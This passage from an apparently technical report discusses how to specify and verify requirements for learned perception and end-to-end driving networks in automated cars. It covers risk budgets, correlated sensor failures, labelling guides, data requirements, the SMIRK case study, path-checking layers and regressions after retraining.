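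The example also assumes independence. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption suits only typical cars, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises, this alone doubles the calculated risk. Their template can handle such cases by using a different formula for each condition, although the worked example uses only one. Errors caused by rain might be independent from one frame to the next, whereas errors caused by a car's reflective surface would persist.

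Another weak point is the list of situations. Salay and colleagues reserve part of the risk budget for situations the list omits. They suggest a reserve of 0.6%, because an American catalogue of situations covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. That reserve seems too small, because those crashes involved human drivers and an automated car can cause harm in ways that people rarely do, as Cruise's taxi did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

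Deriving a perception requirement from a vehicle requirement is still better than starting from accuracy. Developers work out how many misses the car can tolerate before it crashes, and their test counts only misses that could lead to a crash. When they retrain the network, they have to repeat the lowest-level tests, but most of the argument that rests on those tests stays the same.

### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

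Recall gives every missed detection the same weight, but the effect on braking can depend heavily on distance. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to detect a stopped vehicle for half a second. If the vehicle is 60 metres away, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 1.6 to 1.8 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. If it is 20 metres away, the deceleration needed rises from 4.8 to 7.4 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road and well beyond it on a wet one.

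Several researchers have proposed scores that account for how dangerous an error is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the effort needed to avoid a collision after each error, much as in this example. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe errors from unsafe ones and leaves hidden objects out of the score. It also measures errors at an object's corners instead of its centre, since the car has to clear the corners. *EPSM* (2025) combines objects and lane markings in one safety score, because an error in one can change how dangerous an error in the other is.

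A planner-centric metric goes further and uses the planning software itself. Engineers run the planner once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how far the two plans differ. A missed car three streets away doesn't change the plan, so it doesn't affect the score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric of this kind. When people compared detection results for the same scene, their judgments matched the metric significantly more often than they matched the existing scores.

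In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector's scores predict good driving. They put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car, drove each one along 36 city routes, and correlated the detectors' scores with how well the car drove. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Score | Correlation with overall driving | Correlation with number of collisions |
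|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the end points of the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Average precision combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. The nuScenes score also accounts for errors in position, size, direction and speed. Both predicted collisions better than the scores that used the planner. Average precision with extra weight for nearby objects predicted collisions best, at 0.955, but it also favoured overly cautious driving that completed less of the route.

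This result is a good reason not to adopt a metric just because its logic is appealing, but the study is too narrow to judge planner-centric metrics in general. Schreier and colleagues used one planner and one simulator, tested two simple measures of the distance between plans, and gave the car perfect information about its lane and the traffic lights. With only 16 detectors, the small differences in the first column mean little.

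Planner-centric scores are also awkward as contract terms. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that engineers can compare these scores only if they use the same planner. A supplier's detector that met such a requirement may fail it after the carmaker updates the planner, even though the detector hasn't changed. If the requirement is in metres or missed frames, both parties can repeat the same measurement, but somebody has to check that the new planner still tolerates the errors the requirement allows.

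One way to do this is with a perception contract, which sets a bound on the perception error so that engineers can verify the controller against it. Researchers have used such contracts to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system, among others, according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). This method directly accounts for whether planners and controllers tolerate or amplify errors. Somebody still has to show that the perception errors stay within the bound, which is difficult because networks such as YOLO and LaneNet come with no specification of their errors.

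### Two sensors with one weakness

If no single detector can meet the requirement, engineers can use several, on the assumption that they won't all fail together. In BMW's example of a partly blocked lane, no single detector could meet the limit of one failure in 2 million, so the system needed three largely independent sensor channels.

Suppose that a camera, a radar and a lidar, with separate software, each miss a stopped car in one encounter out of 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all three sensors miss the car in one encounter out of a billion. But suppose that one in ten of each sensor's misses has a common cause, such as dense spray from a lorry that blinds all three at once. Even if the other misses remain independent, all three sensors then miss the car in about one encounter out of 10,000.

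| | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Common cause once in 10,000 encounters | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each channel on its own performs the same in both rows. With the common cause, though, a pair of channels misses the car 100 times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would give, and a third channel barely reduces the misses.

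Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels. If each fails with a small probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p².

In the spray example, the correlation ρ is about 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the joint failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

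Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made hardly any difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network prevents only about 40% of the first one's misses. The researchers could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but each network then performed worse.

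These were toy problems, and a camera and a radar have less in common than two networks given the same image. In another of their experiments, networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions had less correlated errors, but the errors were still far from independent. It would be unwise to assume that real sensors' errors are independent without measuring them.

For the pair in the example, engineers would need a few million observations to show that the correlation is no more than about 0.001. Testing the pair's joint miss rate directly would take roughly as many. Dividing the requirement between two channels therefore saves little testing unless there is some other good reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

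The system also has to decide what to do when the channels disagree. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) points out that redundancy alone does not establish which of them is right. If the car brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of all three. If it brakes only when two out of three agree, a false alarm from one channel can't trigger braking, but the chance of overlooking a real car rises from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ if the channels' misses are independent.

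A sensible specification would therefore include requirements for the channels as a group. It could list the likely causes of the channels failing together, such as spray, low sun, a shared power supply or shared training images, and require at least one channel to detect the stopped car in each case. If no channel can detect it, the condition belongs outside the ODD.

### Breakdown in practice

The interviews by Habibullah and colleagues give some idea of how engineers handle this in practice. The researchers spoke to 19 participants in seven groups between December 2021 and April 2022. Requirements breakdown came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants discussed it, though they did not necessarily all use it or find it difficult.

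The researchers sent open calls to the Swedish car industry, approached people they knew, and asked those people for more names. As with the interviews about ODDs, a convenience sample doesn't show how common a problem is. Habibullah and colleagues consider the sample relatively representative, partly because few new topics emerged after the fifth interview. That suggests they had heard most of what this group had to say, but engineers in Detroit or Shenzhen might have answered differently. People may also be less frank when colleagues are listening.

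Several participants defended the breakdown. One said that a team has to split the problem because it can't work on all of it at once. Another liked to keep the top-level functions separate from the technology, because the functions could stay the same for 100 years while everything beneath them changed. A third said that connecting the quality of a function to performance figures for perception was hard but necessary.

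Other participants described where it stops working. One said that the classic methods still suited the rest of the car, but the automated-driving software had only high-level measures for qualities such as safety and comfort. Another had found that a small deviation in a learned component could ruin the whole system instead of making it slightly worse, which makes it hard to divide an error budget among components. A third said that when a system missed its targets, it was hard to find the module responsible, and that sometimes each module worked but the combination behaved strangely.

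One engineer described the breakdown of requirements as a hierarchy in which people have to work in both directions. The York study seems to have done this when it calculated a required accuracy of 0.973 but accepted 0.889, partly because of its validation results. It is fine to revise a requirement that a component can't meet, as long as the requirements above it are also revisited, so that somebody either finds the missing safety elsewhere or accepts a less capable car.

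The links between requirements were weakest at the lowest level. A participant who worked on image quality said that engineers can set objective requirements for properties such as sharpness, but that these do not translate linearly into a network's performance. Another found it difficult to write good requirements for data and labels and link them to the car's functions, because the range of possible inputs is enormous.

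## Specifying training data and labels

A requirement such as "find at least 99% of pedestrians" leaves open whether some people, such as someone pushing a bicycle, count as pedestrians. A neural network learns an answer from its labelled training images. The people who label these images normally follow a guide that defines each class of object and how to mark it. In the open cases, the guide and the labelled images are the real specification. They also determine the test results, because engineers count hits and misses against the labels.

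### The bicycle and the lane change

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle when Uber's test car killed her. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, 2025), which describes a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, so she would count as one. Waymo's public dataset has separate classes for pedestrians, bicyclists and bicycles, so its labellers need a rule for people pushing bicycles. They could draw separate boxes around the person and the bicycle, or one box around both. A labelling format proposed by ASAM also allows labellers to mark both objects and record that they belong together.

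The choice can change how the car drives. If the guide classifies her as a cyclist, the prediction software may assign her a speed of 15 km/h, which would take her 8.3 metres in two seconds. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, she would cover 2.8 metres in that time.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a set of German street images. They split the question "Is it a pedestrian?" into whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. Only people who are walking, running or standing count as pedestrians. The first question excludes a poster of a standing woman. Under the second, someone pushing a bicycle would presumably count and a seated wheelchair user would not, although the paper discusses neither case. A network trained and tested only on this class could miss every wheelchair user and still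 score 100% recall.

Sometimes the number of available labels determines which classes are included. The detection task in *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) merges similar classes and leaves out those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which reduces the dataset's 23 labelled classes to 10. That is reasonable for a research benchmark, but a carmaker shouldn't use the number of available labels to decide what its car must recognise.

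A labelling guide also needs a rule for when a lane change occurs. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. Its edge reaches the line after 0.95 seconds, its centre after 1.85 seconds, and the whole car is across after 2.75 seconds. The guide could use any of these moments.

The EU's cut-in formula starts timing when the other car is 30 cm into the lane, which happens after 1.25 seconds here. If the labelling guide assigns a car to a lane by its centre, a network that reproduces the labels perfectly reports the lane change 0.6 seconds after the formula starts timing. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap shrinks by 10 metres during this delay. In a case the formula classes as just avoidable, a system that waited for the new label would hit the other car at about 39 km/h. Good planning software would also use the other car's sideways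 position, but the example shows why the labelling guide should be compared with the vehicle requirements.

### What a data requirement contains

A poor data requirement might read, "The data shall include sufficient pedestrians in bad weather, labelled to a high standard." Nobody can check this, so a supplier could claim to meet it with almost any collection of images. A good requirement covers at least the five subjects below. The figures given there are invented.

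| Subject | Requirement for a pedestrian test set |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the ODD | Include day and night, each in dry weather and in rain up to 7.6 mm/h |
| Rare cases | Include at least 1,825 different pedestrians at night in rain, of whom at least 100 are pushing bicycles |
| Label accuracy | Draw each box around the whole visible person, at most 10% too large in either direction; in a random sample of 1,000 boxes, at most 10 may break this rule |
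| Separation | Use no person or stretch of road that also appears in the training images |
| Sensor settings | Record with the production camera, at its production height, resolution, exposure and compression settings |

The separation of training and test images needs this much detail because neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical. If engineers divide the images at random, the network will be tested on almost the same pictures it was trained on. Sensor settings matter because a change of camera or compression can alter how pedestrians appear in the images the network receives.

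The figure of 1,825 comes from a standard formula. Suppose that engineers expect the network to miss about 5% of pedestrians at night in rain, and want to know the true rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. They need

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

different pedestrians. A margin of two points would take about 460, and half a point about 7,300. As with the faded signs in the aviation example, ten successive images of one person are not ten independent cases.

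If only one in 500 pedestrians recorded in ordinary driving appears at night in rain, engineers would have to record more than 900,000 pedestrians to get 1,825 in those conditions. They would do better to collect extra data on rainy nights. The test set would then overrepresent those conditions, so its overall score would need correcting. For example, if a system misses 5% of pedestrians at night in rain and 1% in other conditions, its miss rate would be 3% on a test set divided equally between the two, but just over 1% on the road. A data requirement should therefore specify which scores engineers report separately and how they weight them in the overall score.

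### Same detectors, different labels

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels can affect a test result. They relabelled four widely used image collections, including KITTI and Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. At least 11 people voted on the class of each object. Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and 5% in Cityscapes. The researchers then scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. The scores below are average precision, out of 100.

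| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

YOLOv8-L's KITTI score fell by almost two thirds with the new labels, although the network had not changed. Much of the drop probably reflects a different rule about small and doubtful objects, rather than oversights by KITTI's labellers. KITTI marks some areas of its images as "don't care" and doesn't require individual labels for objects in them, but the new labels include these objects. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed reduces the number missing from KITTI from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of the original total.

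The first three detectors had been trained on the old labels and apparently learned the old rule from them. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, scored better under the new rule. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings stay largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rises from fourth of six detectors to first. A carmaker choosing a supplier by KITTI score could pick a different supplier depending on which labels were used.

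Missing labels can make even a perfect detector fail a precision requirement. Suppose the labels omit 10 of 100 pedestrians. A perfect detector finds all 100, but 10 of its detections are counted as false, so its measured precision is 90%, below the 95% in the earlier pedestrian requirement. Tuning the detector to pass would make it miss real pedestrians.

How complete the labels must be is also hard to specify. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues checked a part of KITTI that had 896 pedestrian labels. They found between 42 and 683 missing pedestrians, depending on the minimum size, how sure the annotators had to be and whether "don't care" areas counted. A requirement such as "Label 99% of all pedestrians" means little unless it specifies these criteria.

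Relabelling doesn't produce perfect labels either. Experts who looked for every visible object in 600 KITTI images estimated that the new labels still missed 11.6% of them (±0.8 points), compared with 41.5% for the old labels. Corrections can also make labels worse. In the 2025 study, asking annotators only whether an object was a pedestrian introduced several hundred new errors, and low-quality methods created more errors than they removed.

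These results are strong evidence that labels change measured performance, but weaker evidence about how well a network would drive after training on better labels, because the comparison in the table used detectors trained on the old labels.

### What practitioners say about labelling

Companies have trouble writing labelling rules. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews that a group centred on Gothenburg held between September 2024 and February 2025. The 20 participants came from six companies, including a carmaker and several suppliers, and from four research organisations, in two European countries and the UK. The study defines annotation requirements as the standards, criteria and instructions that guide labelling.

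The five main problems in specifying labels are rare cases, ambiguous rules, rules that change during a project, inconsistent rules and a lack of resources. Participants in 16 of the 19 interviews mentioned rare cases. One example was uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Another was the instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators may interpret differently. Adding detail also causes problems. Labelling guides often run to more than 140 pages, and one participant thought it contradictory to want a guide that is both concise and complete.

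Limited money and time make this harder. One participant said manual checks were cut from 10% to 5%, and another said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. When rules change, teams can also lose track of which labels follow which version. One participant could not work out which version had caused a particular problem.

The recommendations fall into three groups: build legal and ethical requirements in early, improve the guides, and check their quality. The most practical advice is to try a guide on a small batch before using it widely, send unclear cases to experts, and record which version of the guide applied to each batch. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) sorts labelling errors into 18 types, including annotators not knowing what the labels are for, which seems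 easy to fix.

The other main study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), draws on the same group interviews as the study by Habibullah and colleagues. It adds a workshop with 25 people from industry, five of whom had also been interviewed. Participants lacked a good measure of whether data were varied enough. One asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough variety among the children it covered, as well as enough children.

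Several participants worried more about consistency than about precise boxes. One said that a box two pixels off was less of a problem than hundreds of annotators putting the same type of object in different classes. Annotators can have a high overall agreement rate and still be inconsistent in this way. If two annotators label 100 people and disagree only about the five who are pushing bicycles, they agree in 95% of cases but in none of the cases that the guide left unclear.

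In the workshop's vote on labelling problems, consistency received the most votes and pixel precision received none. Participants cast only 31 votes on this topic, so the 16% for consistency amounts to five votes, one more than correctness received. The vote supports the interview findings but is too small to establish a ranking.

Heyn and colleagues also describe how labelling affects contracts. Carmakers traditionally write a specification, send it to several suppliers and choose one, often the cheapest. Participants in their study said that this doesn't work when neither side knows at the start which data the network will need. One supplier's customers required it never to miss a pedestrian, which left the supplier to work out feasible requirements for each component. Heyn and colleagues recommend closer partnerships and accept that a data specification can emerge only in stages.

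That advice is sensible, but a contract still needs enforceable terms. The two sides could leave the final number of images open but agree on how to measure consistency, how to approve a new version of the guide and who pays for relabelling.

Both studies found ambiguous rules, a lack of agreed measures and too little feedback between the people who write the rules and those who apply them. A smaller University of Gothenburg study based on ten interviews, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, also found a lack of guidelines and metrics for selecting training data. The agreement is some evidence for these findings, though the two larger studies share some researchers and a network of contacts.

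Interviews can't show how common these problems are or how much they harm a detector. Saeeda and colleagues base their account of how vague rules lead to unsafe systems on what participants believe. Researchers could test this account directly by having two groups label the same images with different versions of a guide, then training the same network on each set of labels.

### SMIRK's data specification

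The most recent complete public data specification is in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The Swedish team followed the AMLAS method and wrote 20 data requirements in four groups.

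| Group | What the data must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Relevant (7) | Images show a road from a vehicle; their format matches the car's sensors; so does the camera position; the road fits the ODD; an image with pedestrians contains exactly one; the pedestrian is of a type that may appear in the ODD; so is any other object |
| Complete (7) | All environmental factors in the ODD; all types of pedestrian in it; speeds from standing still to 15 km/h; all angles of an upright pedestrian; distances from 10 to 100 m; different levels of occlusion; effects of known system failures |
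| Balanced (3) | Fair representation by gender; fair representation by age; examples both with and without pedestrians |
| Accurate (3) | Each box contains the whole pedestrian; no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than necessary; every pedestrian has a correct label |

The limit on box size is a good requirement because anyone can measure whether a box meets it. For a pedestrian 40 pixels tall, the box may be up to four pixels too tall. The requirement to include the "complete range of environmental factors" is poor because it doesn't list the factors or specify how many images each needs. The team had removed the word "sufficient" from an older version to be more specific, but "complete" is hardly better. The vague wording does little harm here because conditions in the ODD hardly vary.

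The simulated camera had a 45-degree angle of view and took ten images a second at 752 by 480 pixels. The team ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures. It also ran 20 with each of five simple shapes, such as cones, to check that the car would not brake for them. A matrix links the data requirements to the component requirements, but it omits the data requirement about examples with and without pedestrians.

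The specification is open enough for readers to compare it with the data. The speed requirement includes stationary pedestrians, but the scripts moved every pedestrian at 1, 2, 3 or 4 m/s, so none stood still throughout a scenario. SMIRK did brake for stationary pedestrians in later system tests, so the gap may have been harmless.

A strict rule kept each pedestrian figure in only one set of data. Three figures appeared in the development data, two in the developers' own tests, and three in a final check by engineers who had not helped build the network. In the developers' tests, the network missed 191 of about 135,000 pedestrian images, but 169 of those misses came from the 778 images in which the person touched the edge of the picture. The miss rate for those images was 22%, with a margin of error of three points if every image is independent, or about nine points if each run of ten images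 is really one case. The paper calls these people "occluded", but the data contain nobody hidden behind an object such as a parked van, whom most readers would also call occluded.

SMIRK also has a second network that rejects images unlike its training data, mainly to prevent braking for cones. In the final check, this network raised the number of missed images of adult men from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600, while misses of women rose only from 74 to 87. The only adult man in that check was a construction worker, and the development data contained no construction workers. The overall miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, still within SMIRK's limit of 7%.

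With the second network, the system did not meet another requirement as written. The specification allows it to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences. It did so in 2.3% of them, and passed only because the results table used a limit of 3%.

The requirement to include every type of pedestrian applied to the data as a whole. Applying it to the development data as well would have put the simulator's only construction worker figure into training, leaving no unfamiliar one for the final check.

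## Specifying end-to-end networks and software that keeps changing

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. Some of these networks learn from recordings that pair camera images with the path a human driver took, so they don't need a labelling guide to settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Such a network may well recognise pedestrians internally, but it doesn't have to list them, so engineers can't check it against most of the perception requirements described so far. Makers also keep retraining these networks, and each new version may drive differently from the one engineers tested.

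### Losing the object list

In the first pedestrian example, perception had 0.3 seconds to report the person, and the model had to find at least 99% of pedestrians. Both requirements assume that one part of the system sends pedestrian positions to another. If an end-to-end network has no such intermediate output, neither requirement can be tested. The requirement on the whole vehicle still applies, but if the car hits the test dummy, an engineer can trace the fault only to the network as a whole.

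Designers can make an end-to-end network output a list of detected objects as well as a path, but the list is less useful than it is in a system of separate modules. In a modular system, the planner receives only what is on the list, so engineers can calculate a crash rate from a miss rate. In an end-to-end network, the path may depend on internal signals that never appear on the list. The car could therefore brake for a person who is missing from the list, or drive toward one who is on it.

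Suppose a network leaves 1% of pedestrians off its list and plans paths that endanger one in ten of those. Its paths also endanger 0.2% of the pedestrians it does list. In total, about 0.3% of pedestrians are endangered, and two thirds of them are on the list. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would therefore remove only about a third of the danger.

### Current designs

GM's *Compound AI* (2026) distinguishes modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning and a structured middle path. Most current designs belong somewhere in the middle.

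Tesla's driving system is probably the closest to pure end-to-end learning. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". When the network steers badly in training, the correction adjusts every stage, including the one that first processes the images. Tesla also has tools that reconstruct the scene in 3D, so its engineers can inspect more than the final path.

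The British company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole driving task and sells it to carmakers. Nissan will combine Wayve's software with its own lidar-based perception in a driver-assistance system due in Japan in fiscal year 2027, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*.

Waymo also trains its model end to end. The parts of the model exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Waymo also keeps the explicit lists of objects and road features mentioned earlier, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it.

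Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a written explanation of what it has detected and how the car will respond, and then produces 64 points for the car to follow, a tenth of a second apart. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

Mobileye combines several AI methods and sensors, and keeps some driving rules out of the learned part of the system. It describes RSS, its safe-distance model, as a set of core safety principles that the system doesn't need to learn.

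### Requirements that still work

A requirement on the whole vehicle doesn't depend on what is inside it, so a test with a dummy on a track works as well for Tesla's network as for any other system. But the vehicle requirement now has to cover everything that lower-level requirements used to cover, so it needs many more tests.

Tesla has applied to sell its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in Europe. EU law lets an authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, named after the clause that allows this, reports more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. The system passed 98.9% of the 6,974 roundabout tests, which leaves about 77 failures. The meaning of these results therefore depends heavily on how Tesla defines "pass"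 and "safety-critical".

Tesla also reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with its system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. The figures also cover the system and its supervising driver together. Tesla argues that the system shouldn't be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring and warnings also contribute to safety. That is fair for a Level 2 product, but the figures cannot show how safely the network drives on its own.

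Engineers can also put requirements on intermediate outputs, as long as they establish that the path depends on them. Requiring the model to mention every cyclist would be of little use if it could write "slow down for the cyclist" and then keep its speed. Nvidia measured how well its model's written explanations agreed with the path. A final round of training improved the agreement by 37%, so the two evidently did not match by default.

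In simulation, Nvidia's model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only a path. These results suggest that writing out the reasons improves the driving. But an engineer would need to know that the written reasons are complete before using them as evidence of what the car detected, and the results don't establish that.

Limits on use, such as the ODD, a maximum speed, and rules about when the driver must have their hands on the wheel, are the easiest to enforce. In its application, Tesla calls its learned path "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations", and it asked for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171. One would let the car exceed the sideways acceleration limit, and another would let it exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

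Limiting speed or acceleration doesn't require understanding the network, because ordinary software can cap both after the network has chosen a path. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved an update that cut how far drivers could let the system exceed the detected speed limit, from 50% to 10%. On a 100 km/h road, this lowered the cap from 150 to 110 km/h. Tesla may be right that a cap sometimes makes driving worse, for example if a sharper swerve would avoid a crash. That is a reason to debate where to set the cap, and it applies equally to hand-written software.

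### Checking the planned path

A separate check lets engineers apply rules to a planner that contains none. Suppose the network proposes a path in Nvidia's format while the car is doing 50 km/h, so the 64 points cover about 89 metres of road. The check could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the sideways acceleration at each point, which is the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, and compare it with the limit.
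2. Move an outline of the car along the path and look for overlaps with other objects, allowing for where they will be at that moment.
3. Compare the gap to the vehicle ahead with a safe-distance formula such as RSS.
4. Look for broken traffic rules, such as a red light or a solid line.
5. If the path fails, ask for another one or switch to a prepared fallback, such as braking in the lane.

What the check catches depends on what it knows.

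| Planned path | What the check has to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a bend of 50 m radius at 50 km/h | Only the path itself | Rejected, since 3.9 m/s² exceeds the limit of 3 m/s² |
| Clips a parked van | Where the van is | Rejected if the van is on the object list |
| Enters a junction on red | The colour of the light | Rejected if the system has read the light correctly |
| Leads into a pedestrian missing from the object list | That somebody is there | Accepted |
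| Leads into deep floodwater | The depth, and a rule about depth | Accepted unless somebody wrote the rule and the car can measure the depth |

Only the first row needs no information about the surroundings. In the fourth, the rule against hitting people is correct and the software applies it correctly, but the check uses the same information as the planner, which wrongly shows an empty road.

As with redundant sensors, a shared weakness can greatly raise the overall failure rate. Suppose the network plans a path into a stopped car in one encounter out of 10,000, and the check misses 1% of bad paths. If the two fail independently, the vehicle follows a bad path in one encounter out of a million. Now suppose nine in ten of the bad paths arise because the shared perception software missed the stopped car. The check accepts all of those, so the rate rises to about one in 11,000. The check then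 stops only about a tenth of the bad paths, even though it catches 99% of them when the perception software has detected the stopped car.

A check therefore needs its own perception, preferably from a different sensor. The specification can then include a perception requirement again, and this can be simpler, such as detecting obstacles without classifying them. Nissan's lidar could do this alongside Wayve's network. Checking rules about school buses or traffic lights still requires software that recognises those objects.

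Independent perception also causes false alarms. At ten paths a second, a check that wrongly rejects one path in a million would do so every 28 hours of driving, which is far too often if it responds by braking hard. A rejection can also come too late. If the network changes its planned path when an obstacle is only 10 metres ahead, a car doing 50 km/h that brakes at once at 7 m/s² still hits the obstacle at 26 km/h.

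Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's checking layer as independent and as a hard backstop. The layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. It is itself based on AI, so part of it presumably needs its own specification. According to Waymo's earlier account of the design, the component that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, so the layer is not entirely separate from that component. Waymo has published no figures for how many dangerous paths the layer stops or how often it stops a good one. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in November, three months after the company described the layer, so the layer must have accepted those paths or acted too late.

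Tesla's cars have a simpler check in their ordinary emergency braking, which Regulation 171 does not allow a Level 2 system to suppress. Tesla reports that emergency braking activates 74–84% less often with its system engaged than when people drive, and treats this as a sign of safer driving. Some of the difference may instead arise because Tesla relies on cameras alone. Glare that hides a stopped car from the driving network may also hide it from the emergency braking, in which case neither reacts and no activation is recorded. When a human driver overlooks a stopped car, the cameras may still detect it and trigger the braking, which is recorded. Collisions are the better measure because they are counted whether or not the software detected anything beforehand.

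### Situations nobody wrote down

The case for learned driving is that written rules cannot cover every situation, as with the list of good reasons for hard braking. Elluswamy makes a similar point about Tesla's old modular software in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He concedes that it was much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult".

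In one of his examples, a car can drive through a puddle or go around it by briefly using an empty oncoming lane. A rulebook would need scores for splashing, for crossing the line and for how empty the oncoming lane is. A network trained on thousands of examples of drivers dealing with puddles can learn a sensible balance without anyone choosing the weights. It can also learn to tell whether an animal beside the road is about to cross. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says a single network also adapts more easily to new places. This approach has let the company deploy in hundreds of cities without detailed maps, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

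Critics reply that many of the situations nobody wrote requirements for are also rare in recorded driving data. Nvidia, which builds these systems, says that end-to-end models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, safety-critical cases because there are few examples to learn from. Flooded underpasses, for instance, are much rarer in driving data than puddles. Mobileye's example, in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, is a baby lying on the road.

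A network trained to copy human drivers also learns their faults, such as rolling through stop signs, and no line of code will contain the decision to do so. Mobileye adds that end-to-end systems are hard to modify for different countries' rules. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo and Mobileye both sell the alternative to pure end-to-end systems, and Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo because of its head start.

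The developers seem right about everyday judgement, where examples are plentiful and rules are clumsy. Their argument is much weaker for rare dangers, where the network has few examples to learn from and a simple rule, such as staying out of water of unknown depth, may be better than none. This favours a learned planner constrained by a few firm rules, which is roughly what Waymo and Mobileye describe. However, nobody has published a comparison of the rival designs in the same traffic, and comparing Tesla's supervised miles with Waymo's driverless ones is not a substitute.

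### After retraining

When engineers edit ordinary software, they can usually tell which functions the edit affects and rerun the tests for those. Retraining a network can change almost all of its parameters, so adding recordings of flooded roads to the training data might also change how the car approaches roundabouts.

An average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one passes 9,920. The new version might have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40. It would meet a requirement that the pass rate must not fall, even if the 40 new failures all involve children. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions case by case. A machine-learning engineer interviewed for a study of changing requirements said that a regression has to be justified by an improvement elsewhere that may matter more. Somebody has to decide what matters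 more, ideally in writing and before seeing the results.

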